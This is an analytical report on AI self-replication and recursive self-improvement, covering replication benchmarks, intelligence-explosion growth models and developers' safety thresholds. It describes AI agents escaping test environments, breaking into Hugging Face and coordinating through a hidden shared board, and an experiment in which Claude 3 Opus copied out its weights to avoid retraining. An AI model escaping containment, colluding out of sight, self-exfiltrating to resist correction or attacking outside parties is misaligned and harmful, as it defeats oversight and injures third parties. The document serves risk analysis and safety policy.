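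Small models could do some of the work of replication. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got itself or its software running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the main trial the article describes, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread through eight simulated devices whose entry points the researchers had left open. It reached all eight in four of five attempts and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 is much too large for such devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a small Llama model on each one. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

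The models that could finish the job were all too large to run on the devices. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. In what it called a rough projection, the company estimated that small models might be able to finish the job by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The projection extrapolates from simplified tests, so even if it is right about those, models could take longer to succeed against defended devices.

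### What the 2026 incidents add

The first of the year's widely reported breakouts involved a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic disclosed in April that it had escaped an isolated test environment, gained internet access and sent a message to a researcher's phone, but the model did not copy its weights anywhere.

The intrusion into Hugging Face was far more serious. Between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of agents, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. It counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through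 an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

Two weeks later, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

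These cases show three parts of the threat model occurring outside the laboratory. Agents acted against outsiders without being told to. At Hugging Face, they gained access to another organisation's computers, which Palisade's agents had done only on servers built for the purpose. They also coordinated in large numbers through a channel their developer did not know about, which no replication test had measured. However, the 1,200 agents were taking part in an evaluation set up by OpenAI, so their number is evidence of coordination but not of copying.

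The incidents also provide evidence about why models might try to spread. Before 2026, that evidence came mostly from staged situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Sceptics can reasonably reply that the researchers had built the situation to provoke this. However, nobody had designed the Hugging Face test to provoke an attack on Hugging Face. If METR is right about the agents' aim, wanting a test score was enough to make them break out, without any wish to survive. That would also limit the danger, since an agent that wants a score has little reason to keep running once the test is over.

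Much of the threat model remains unobserved. None of the agents supported itself financially or established a lasting presence that people could not remove. No deaths or losses approached the scale that OpenAI's framework requires. AISI's quick response shows that people can contain such agents when monitoring them. OpenAI's slower response is less reassuring, because the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI understood that its own agents had caused it.

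### From the parts to the whole

A model can score well on separate tests of replication skills and still be unlikely to replicate, because it must complete every step. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four in a single pass only 13% of the time. An average can be even more misleading. A model that scored 100% on obtaining money, 100% on obtaining weights, 40% on copying and zero on persisting would average 60% but never survive. AISI's figure of more than 60% is also an average, over skills that AISI found to be uneven.

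Anthropic's small models could carry out individual steps of self-replication, but The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that they struggled to complete the whole sequence. Similarly, Opus 4 broke in every time but produced a working copy in only 2 of 36 runs.

Yet the multiplication can also make replication look harder than it is, because an agent can often retry a failed step and a population of copies doesn't need every member to succeed. The population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it, the same condition epidemiologists use for infections. If each copy finds and attacks *a* suitable machines, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*, then *a* × *s* must be greater than 1. A copy would have to find about 17 suitable machines at Opus 4's success rate of 6%, but only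 two at a rate of 81%.

The 2026 tests measured *s* against weak targets but give almost no information about *a*, which depends on how many machines are powerful enough, reachable and badly defended, and on how soon defenders notice. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and on that assumption it produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The researchers call that figure an upper limit. The simulation also seems to give every copy Opus 4.6's success rate, although Opus installed copies of Qwen rather than of itself.

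In 2025, success at the separate steps was therefore weak evidence that agents could replicate autonomously. The evidence is now stronger for one part of the process, because researchers have observed agents complete the whole sequence from breaking into a machine to running a copy on it. We can still only infer that the same agents could find suitable targets on their own, cover their costs and outlast defenders who are looking for them.

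### From "not yet seen" to "not a real risk"

O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a local language model to spread copies of itself in the wild. How reassuring that is depends on whether such spread was possible and whether anyone would have noticed it.

Rogue replication could not have happened for most of the period that sceptics have in mind. Models in 2023 failed all but the easiest tasks. Opus 4, released in May 2025, rarely produced a working copy even when Palisade later directed it at an undefended server. Both sides would have predicted no rogue replicators in those years, so their absence does not favour either. Their absence has begun to provide some evidence since the spring of 2026, because capable open-weight models are free to download and the hardware is cheap to rent, so a malicious person could at least have tried. If nobody has succeeded,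 the most likely reasons are that suitable machines are scarce and that ordinary defences work.

Large models would probably attract attention for the reason O'Reilly gave, so the fact that none have been found is fairly good evidence that they are not spreading. A slow replicator might hide on household devices for some time, however. Centrum.cz notes that criminals already control millions of cheap television boxes without their owners' knowledge. Anthropic estimated that 133,000 copies on such devices would have the combined computing power of at most about 40 high-end data-centre processors. When its researchers ran one mid-sized model across 15 boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds. A population like that could be extremely hard to remove but still be far from causing mass harm.

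A clean record also sets only a loose upper limit on how often rare behaviour occurs. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs had passed without incident, the true rate of unsanctioned action could still have been as high as about 2.5%, by the usual statistical rule for zero events. At that rate, a company running 10,000 similar tests would expect about 250 cases. As of June 2026, no developer had ever reported its agents mounting an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but that record was no help in predicting what happened in July.

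This evidence makes low ability a poor reason for leaving replication without a threshold, though it doesn't establish that replication will cause severe harm. OpenAI gave a different reason when it reclassified the ability in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards in its policy, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. Both companies relaxed their rules on replication while measured ability was rising steeply.

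The sceptical view can be tested. If small models pass the full sequence on ordinary devices, people release them, and defenders easily keep removing them for a year or two, the belief that replication is nearly irreversible will look wrong. Nobody has that evidence yet, because small models are only now becoming good enough to provide it.

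## The theory behind AI research thresholds

The mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits him with introducing the idea. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised that term, thought it likely that an AI would at some point become far smarter than anything else around, and that this would take weeks or hours.

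An AI research threshold doesn't need anything so extreme. It rests on five steps, and the evidence gets thinner from one to the next.

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does research work | Observed |
| Research speeds up as a result | Observed in part, with the size in dispute |
| Faster research produces better AI | Observed while people led the research; assumed to hold once AI leads it |
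| Each round of improvement speeds up the next | Modelled |
| People can no longer oversee the process | Assumed |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI contributes most to the parts that involve programming, and it generates half of the new code at Google. It has also shown some skill at choosing ideas. In a few tests, AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark.

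The evidence that this speeds up research as a whole is recent and contested. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

The record of research producing better AI is longer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But people did most of that research, so the record does not show whether AI would find improvements of the same quality.

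### When one improvement speeds up the next

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow overlooks the possibility that machines get harder to design as they improve. In January 2018, a blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compared machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The post argued that if machine design works the same way, a machine could keep improving itself without an explosion, and that people who predict one have to explain why design is different.

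Economists have a standard model for this problem, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economies need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Applied to AI, it tracks two quantities. *S* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort. The model says that

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

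where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually at most 1, because twice as many researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If the number of researchers stays the same, *S* keeps growing but ever more slowly.

Automation changes *R*. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

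growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ−β)

Without further help from people or new chips, progress now speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, so progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls this ratio the returns to software research.

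With β = 1, each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest difference in *r* determines whether that takes six years or twenty. Even the accelerating case is slow by Yudkowsky's standard, because more than five years pass before doublings take less than four months.

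Taken literally, the equation with *r* = 1.2 makes *S* infinite after about 7.7 years. Forethought explains why this won't happen. In the equation, every improvement takes effect at once, but a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can contribute to the next one. Forethought calls this delay the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each generation gains. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which Forethought treats as the default outcome of a strong feedback loop.

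The model also leaves out gains in intelligence, describing an ever larger workforce of AI researchers who are no smarter than the first ones. Forethought therefore regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter. But nobody knows how to measure intelligence in a way that would let *S* represent it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so whether progress counts as "accelerating" can depend on the scale.

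### What is known about *r*

If growth has been fairly steady, we can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. That is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so the estimate is compatible with either.

The inputs to this calculation are poor. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5x a year, for the main training phase of small models, to 10x a year, for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate implies an *r* of about 0.4 and the highest an *r* of about 2.1. Part of this spread exists because the studies measure somewhat different things, and it isn't clear which measure is the right one to use.

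Research effort is no easier to measure. It combines people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI as a researcher, each weighted by its share of spending. Public headcounts don't separate researchers from a company's other staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI as a researcher. If that spending has risen fast and is already large, then research effort has grown faster than they assume, and *r* is lower.

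In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI tried to account for this uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper separates two ways in which AI progress can feed back into research. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, and more efficient AI gets more done on the tasks it already performs. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is on the borderline. When he drew the unknown quantities at random from their plausible ranges, this acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty.

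The 49% result is the share of parameter values in one model that produce an explosion, not the probability that one will happen. It does show that the historical data do not rule out either outcome, so a confident claim in either direction has to rest on something else.

Ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, as sceptics often say. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached that conclusion from their own model, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay on Noah Smith's blog. But this only shows that β is greater than zero, which everyone who uses the standard model already assumes. Progress can still accelerate if automated research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

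Experts tend to take the possibility seriously. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk. Experts can agree that something could happen without thinking it likely. When METR asked experts for probabilities in 2025, their median estimate was a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance at 8%.

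### Bottlenecks

The main objection to the simple model is that AI research requires computing power as well as thinking. Researchers test their ideas by training models on expensive chips, and these experiments used an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this objection in 2025, and Chan and colleagues list it among the reasons automation might speed up research less than people expect.

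Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times faster but does nothing for the other 20%. A project that took 100 days would now take 28, with 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the project could never run more than five times faster.

This limits some of the more striking forecasts. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI works faster and never stops. If automated researchers did 80% of a project's work at that rate and the other 20% stayed as slow as before, the whole project would go only 4.6 times faster.

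The arithmetic depends on the slow part staying slow. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. If computing power and research labour are strong complements, adding labour alone soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggested that the two inputs are substitutes. The other, which allows for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, suggested that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper led by Cunningham, which calls these findings inconclusive.

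People who expect acceleration reply that researchers with more time to think can choose their experiments better, run them at a smaller scale or stop failures earlier, which reduces the slow work. If the slow part of the project fell from 20% to 5%, the whole project would run about seven times faster. They also argue that computing power isn't fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop already operates in individual companies, though more slowly than the software loop.

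The best reply to the bottleneck objection is that a bottleneck limits how much research speeds up but need not prevent it from speeding up. At 3.6 times the usual speed, a laboratory would make more than three and a half years of progress in one year. This would not be the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, but a company that needs a year to design and test new safeguards would have much less time to respond to each new ability. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a sudden leap to superintelligence but a much weaker one against a threshold for faster research.

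A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that algorithms may have improved quickly only because computing power was growing quickly at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances bring large gains in big models and small gains in little ones. In an extreme case, automated researchers might find algorithms that bring no gains until someone builds much larger data centres. Alternatively, researchers may have found advances of this kind because they expected bigger computers and had no reason to look for others. The historical record can't separate these explanations, because computing power never stopped growing.

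The loop may also improve some abilities faster than others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that this is much harder in other fields. Salvaggio makes a similar complaint about the benchmarks used to show acceleration. In an experiment he describes, researchers gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, because they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly stopped working.

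AI might also improve only part of the research process, which would cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If the software running on the chips already achieves 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people.

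Uneven acceleration could still matter for a safety framework. Breaking into a computer also has a checkable result, so a feedback loop that improved models only at tasks with checkable results could make them more dangerous in cyberattacks long before it produced a good general scientist.

### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes complete automation, which no laboratory has reached. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it to the present, when AI helps human researchers. They ask for the conditions of a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff or computing power. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

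- the return to research, which is the *r* of the simple model;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only when those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

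The best available estimate falls short of that. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start of that period, their productivity rose 9% with each point. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and each turn of the loop would add less than the one before.

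Both sides can dispute the 9% figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate because it is based on the engineers' own impressions. The gain also concerns engineers' tasks, and research needs other inputs. These problems suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

But 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the paper's authors believe the benefit per point has been rising. If productivity rose from 1.1 to 4 times the old level over the last eight points, each of those points was worth more than 15%, and the loop had already passed the threshold by the end. In a research note published by METR (2026) in July, two of them called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

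The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figure would need to rise by a factor of only about 1.7.

Naam credits their paper for the model in his chart of the loop, so the disagreement is largely about what numbers to put into it. The productivity estimate alone could explain the disagreement. If AI had made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than the four times that Anthropic's engineers reported, the same formula would put the loop five to ten times below the threshold. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so an estimate near Naam's range is not unreasonable. Naam also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated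 AI, and that better data are needed.

None of these figures can be inferred from how fast AI is improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for the loop, similar to the one for copies of a replicating agent. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and when it is above 1, improvements compound from one generation to the next. A laboratory could pass that point before anyone notices an acceleration, and it could also progress very quickly without reaching it, for example by buying more chips. So Naam's observation that progress has not visibly accelerated is weaker evidence against the loop than it appears, and a burst of fast progress would be weak evidence for it.

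### Weak and strong recursion

Much of the public argument about recursive self-improvement is confused because people use the term for different things. According to METR's note, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to run without people or to make growth faster than exponential.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but is writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths made iron with iron tools, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Ball thinks this has never happened in any field. He sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at AI companies, on a large and growing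 scale, and almost none of strong recursion.

He concludes from this that handing the development of AI over to AI would be a bad idea and that the law should forbid it. He thinks using AI as a tool to build AI is normal and shouldn't be banned, but that it should come with outside evaluators, audits and public reports of serious incidents. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is still useful.

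The distinction between weak and strong recursion concerns who directs the research, whereas the growth model concerns how fast the research goes. A laboratory where people choose every project could still have a self-sustaining acceleration if each new model made its staff productive enough. An AI might also build its successor without any help but improve it only slightly, and then the process would gradually stop. The lack of evidence for strong recursion is therefore little reassurance that progress will be slow. Ball expects that weak recursion could make capabilities rise faster than ever over the next year or so, including in dangerous fields such as biology.

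### From acceleration to loss of control

The growth model supports the prediction that AI research will accelerate, but not the prediction that humans will lose control of it, though people often treat the two as one. The model has no variable for oversight, and an *r* of 1.2 would be highly beneficial if people could keep checking what the AI produced.

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap. If a laboratory's output grew 3.6-fold but its reviewers could read no more than before, they would go from checking all of it to checking 28%. The work might also be harder to understand, and people who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

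Automation could also narrow the gap. It frees researchers' time, which they could spend on review. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work and can be monitored constantly, which human employees would object to. Other AI systems could do much of the monitoring. Whether the gap narrows overall depends on what companies do with the time they save, and a company racing its rivals may well spend it building the next model.

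The argument that speed itself is dangerous has some force, though it is an argument and not a measurement. Forethought's analysis adds three concerns to the usual one that safeguards would fall behind:

- One AI with bad aims could corrupt all of its successors.
- Larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from moderately dangerous ones.
- A lead of a few months would become a much larger lead in capability, so the winner might take everything.

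Chan and colleagues argue that safeguards might fall behind because research is easiest to automate where success is easy to measure, and safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. The risk that one AI could corrupt its successors, by contrast, depends on how much of the work people have delegated to AI and has little to do with speed, so it could arise even in a laboratory progressing at an ordinary pace.

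Smith questions whether speed adds much to the danger. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years even at the present steady rate. He also argues that slowing down would be a poor defence against an intelligence explosion, because if one is coming in 2032, halving the pace of progress would only postpone it to 2037. He is right that very capable AI would be dangerous however it arrived. But steady progress lets people learn from a series of less capable models, and five more years of that could matter a great deal if they used the time well.

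Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says only that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Nobody has the data to support a stronger claim. Chan and colleagues found little evidence on how automation affects oversight, including how often human reviewers miss mistakes made by AI and whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

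Companies could collect this information now. Chan and colleagues propose that companies count how often AI systems subvert the research process, recheck past work to see what reviewers missed, and record how researchers spend their time. If reviewers caught a smaller share of errors as research sped up, that would be the first observational evidence for the last step of the argument. An unchanged share at a laboratory that had doubled its speed would be evidence against it.

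## Where the AI research line is drawn and whether it can be measured

Developers set their AI research thresholds before anyone had collected such data on oversight, and they did not agree on what to measure. Some thresholds describe a skill, some how much a model helps the developer's staff, and others how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

| Threshold | What the model must do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
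| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
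| Anthropic | Compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year | Discussion in the company's public risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels" | A safety review before public release and before large-scale internal use |
| Amazon | Fully automate AI research and development | No release without suitable safeguards |

OpenAI wrote its two levels in April 2025 and appears to still use them. Google DeepMind's review requires a safety case, a detailed argument that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company extended these reviews to internal use because a model that does AI research can cause trouble before anyone outside the company has access to it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "Tracked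 Capability Levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

Anthropic's wording has changed the most. Its March 2025 policy also included a lower threshold, that of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher". A model that reached it needed protections Anthropic called ASL-3, and the company promised to pause development if it could not provide them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic had by then deleted an earlier promise to plan its finances around such a pause. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Semafor reported.

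Anthropic's old threshold measures whether a model can do a junior researcher's work, while the new one measures the pace of progress. A model might do everything a junior researcher does and hardly change that pace, because the supply of chips still limits experiments. The pace can also double for reasons largely unrelated to any model's skill, such as a large purchase of hardware.

At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security measures, without the other protections it requires at High for cybersecurity. OpenAI treats this level mainly as a milestone by which it should have made good progress on the larger investments needed for Critical. The difference in protections has had little practical effect so far, because the first model OpenAI released at High for self-improvement had also reached Critical for cybersecurity.

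OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. This reasoning makes some sense for weapons, since withholding instructions achieves little once anyone can get them elsewhere. It applies poorly to AI research, because if OpenAI's staff can no longer follow what their own systems are doing, another developer's weaker safeguards do not help them understand those systems.

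### Why two times, and why five

OpenAI says it has a Critical level because AI might advance faster than oversight can follow. But it doesn't derive the one-fifth figure from this concern or explain why a third or a tenth would be wrong.

Anthropic has been more exact about the size of its threshold than about the reason for it. In an earlier version of its policy, it estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate, compressed into one, would be an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. This calculation does not connect a thousandfold increase to the point at which people lose control.

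A developer could derive such a number from the time it needs to test each new generation and adapt its safeguards. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company that needs ten weeks for testing and safeguards would begin to fall behind once generations arrived less than ten weeks apart, so its threshold should be a twofold speed-up. A fivefold threshold would be defensible if the company needed only four weeks, but a company that needed 16 weeks would have no margin left at 1.25 times the 2024 pace.

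This calculation is crude because a company can test several models at once and hire more testers, but it uses quantities that every developer could record. The choice of two or five is therefore arbitrary only because there are no published data.

The two numbers are also hard to compare because OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic against an average over six years. If progress in 2024 was faster than that average, the gap between the two thresholds is larger than the gap between five and two.

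Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in a critique in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that no framework they reviewed states how much remaining risk the company would accept or describes a process for estimating that risk. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework and Anthropic's March 2025 framework, but OpenAI's later framework has the same gap. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without giving a figure.

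The usual defence is that nobody can calculate such a probability, and a made-up one would give false confidence. Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess, if published, lets other people see and criticise the beliefs behind a decision. Their answer seems right for this threshold. If one company accepts a fivefold acceleration and another worries at twofold, they presumably have different beliefs about how well they can oversee their models, and outsiders currently can't tell what those beliefs are.

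### How late a backward-looking trigger fires

OpenAI's one-fifth rule is a lagging indicator. The progress made before it triggers, measured in time at the old rate, equals the pace relative to that rate multiplied by the length of the wait.

| Pace | How long it must last | Progress at the old rate | Months ahead of the old schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 24 months | 12 |
| 5× | 3 months | 15 months | 12 |
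| 5× | 4 months | 20 months | 16 |
| 5× | 6 months | 30 months | 24 |

If "several months" means four, OpenAI will have made progress that would have taken 20 months at the 2024 pace before it reaches the threshold. At four weeks a generation, it will have built about four generations of models, each as large a step as the one from o1 to o3. If Anthropic waited a full year to observe the doubling in its own threshold, it would end up about as far ahead of the old schedule as OpenAI would after three months, even though Anthropic's threshold looks much stricter.

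The table favors OpenAI because it assumes that research jumps from the normal pace to five times that pace overnight. If the pace climbed evenly over a year instead, the laboratory would make 36 months of normal progress during the climb and another 20 during the four months it waited for confirmation, for a total of 56 months of progress in 16 months.

A steady fourfold acceleration would never set off this trigger, even though the laboratory would make as much progress in two years as it would have made in eight at the 2024 pace.

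OpenAI can reasonably reply that the lagging indicator is only a backstop. The other definition of Critical, a superhuman research scientist, should be met first, and the High level should come earlier still. But OpenAI gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The phrase could mean a model that beats the best people at every part of research, or one that beats them at most parts and is very bad at the rest. On the stricter reading, AI would already be better than anyone at every part of research before the developer had to stop, which would leave little time to prepare.

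Critics of OpenAI's high threshold tend to miss a good argument for it, though, which is that large accelerations are easier to detect. Epoch AI's estimate of how long better training algorithms take to double efficiency has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using the slow end as the baseline and the fast end for the present would show a threefold acceleration where nothing had changed. That error would exceed a twofold threshold but not a fivefold one. Applying one method to both periods will cancel out some of the error, but probably not all of it, so Anthropic's lower threshold protects better only if the company can measure acceleration well.

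In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no sign of how it would do so. Effective computing power is calculated from other estimates, and different methods give different growth rates. OpenAI's unit, "a generation", is even less precise. A company decides for itself when to call a model new, and the framework gives no way to determine whether two releases are as far apart as o1 and o3 were.

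OpenAI's rule applies when a model causes the acceleration, and even a perfect measure of pace would not identify the cause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes a steep acceleration that year in one of the company's main measures of progress. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. He may well be right, but the rule would depend on that judgement, and the company making it would have to stop development if it decided that a model was the cause.

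### How developers decide that a model is below the line

OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the threshold has been crossed or ask for more expensive studies, such as outside evaluations. The group considers the "totality of available evidence" rather than the scores alone. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

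Amazon's 2025 assessment of its Nova Premier model shows why the first such decisions were easy. Amazon's threshold is full automation of AI research, and one of its tests was RE-Bench, METR's 2024 benchmark. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts given the same time on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. An agent that can't manage problems like these certainly can't run a whole research programme, so a poor result is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Amazon judged Nova Premier safe to release.

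The reasoning does not work in the other direction, because an agent that beats the experts on all seven problems may still be unable to choose a research question or notice that a month of work has gone wrong. The comparison also depends on the time allowed, so the same benchmark could support opposite claims about whether AI is far ahead of people or far behind them. In METR's original results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

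As scores rise, tests like RE-Bench can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, and developers have to rely more on other evidence. Anthropic, for example, has asked its own staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Employees see failures that no benchmark covers, but they also have loyalties and financial interests, and they may misjudge how much a tool helps them.

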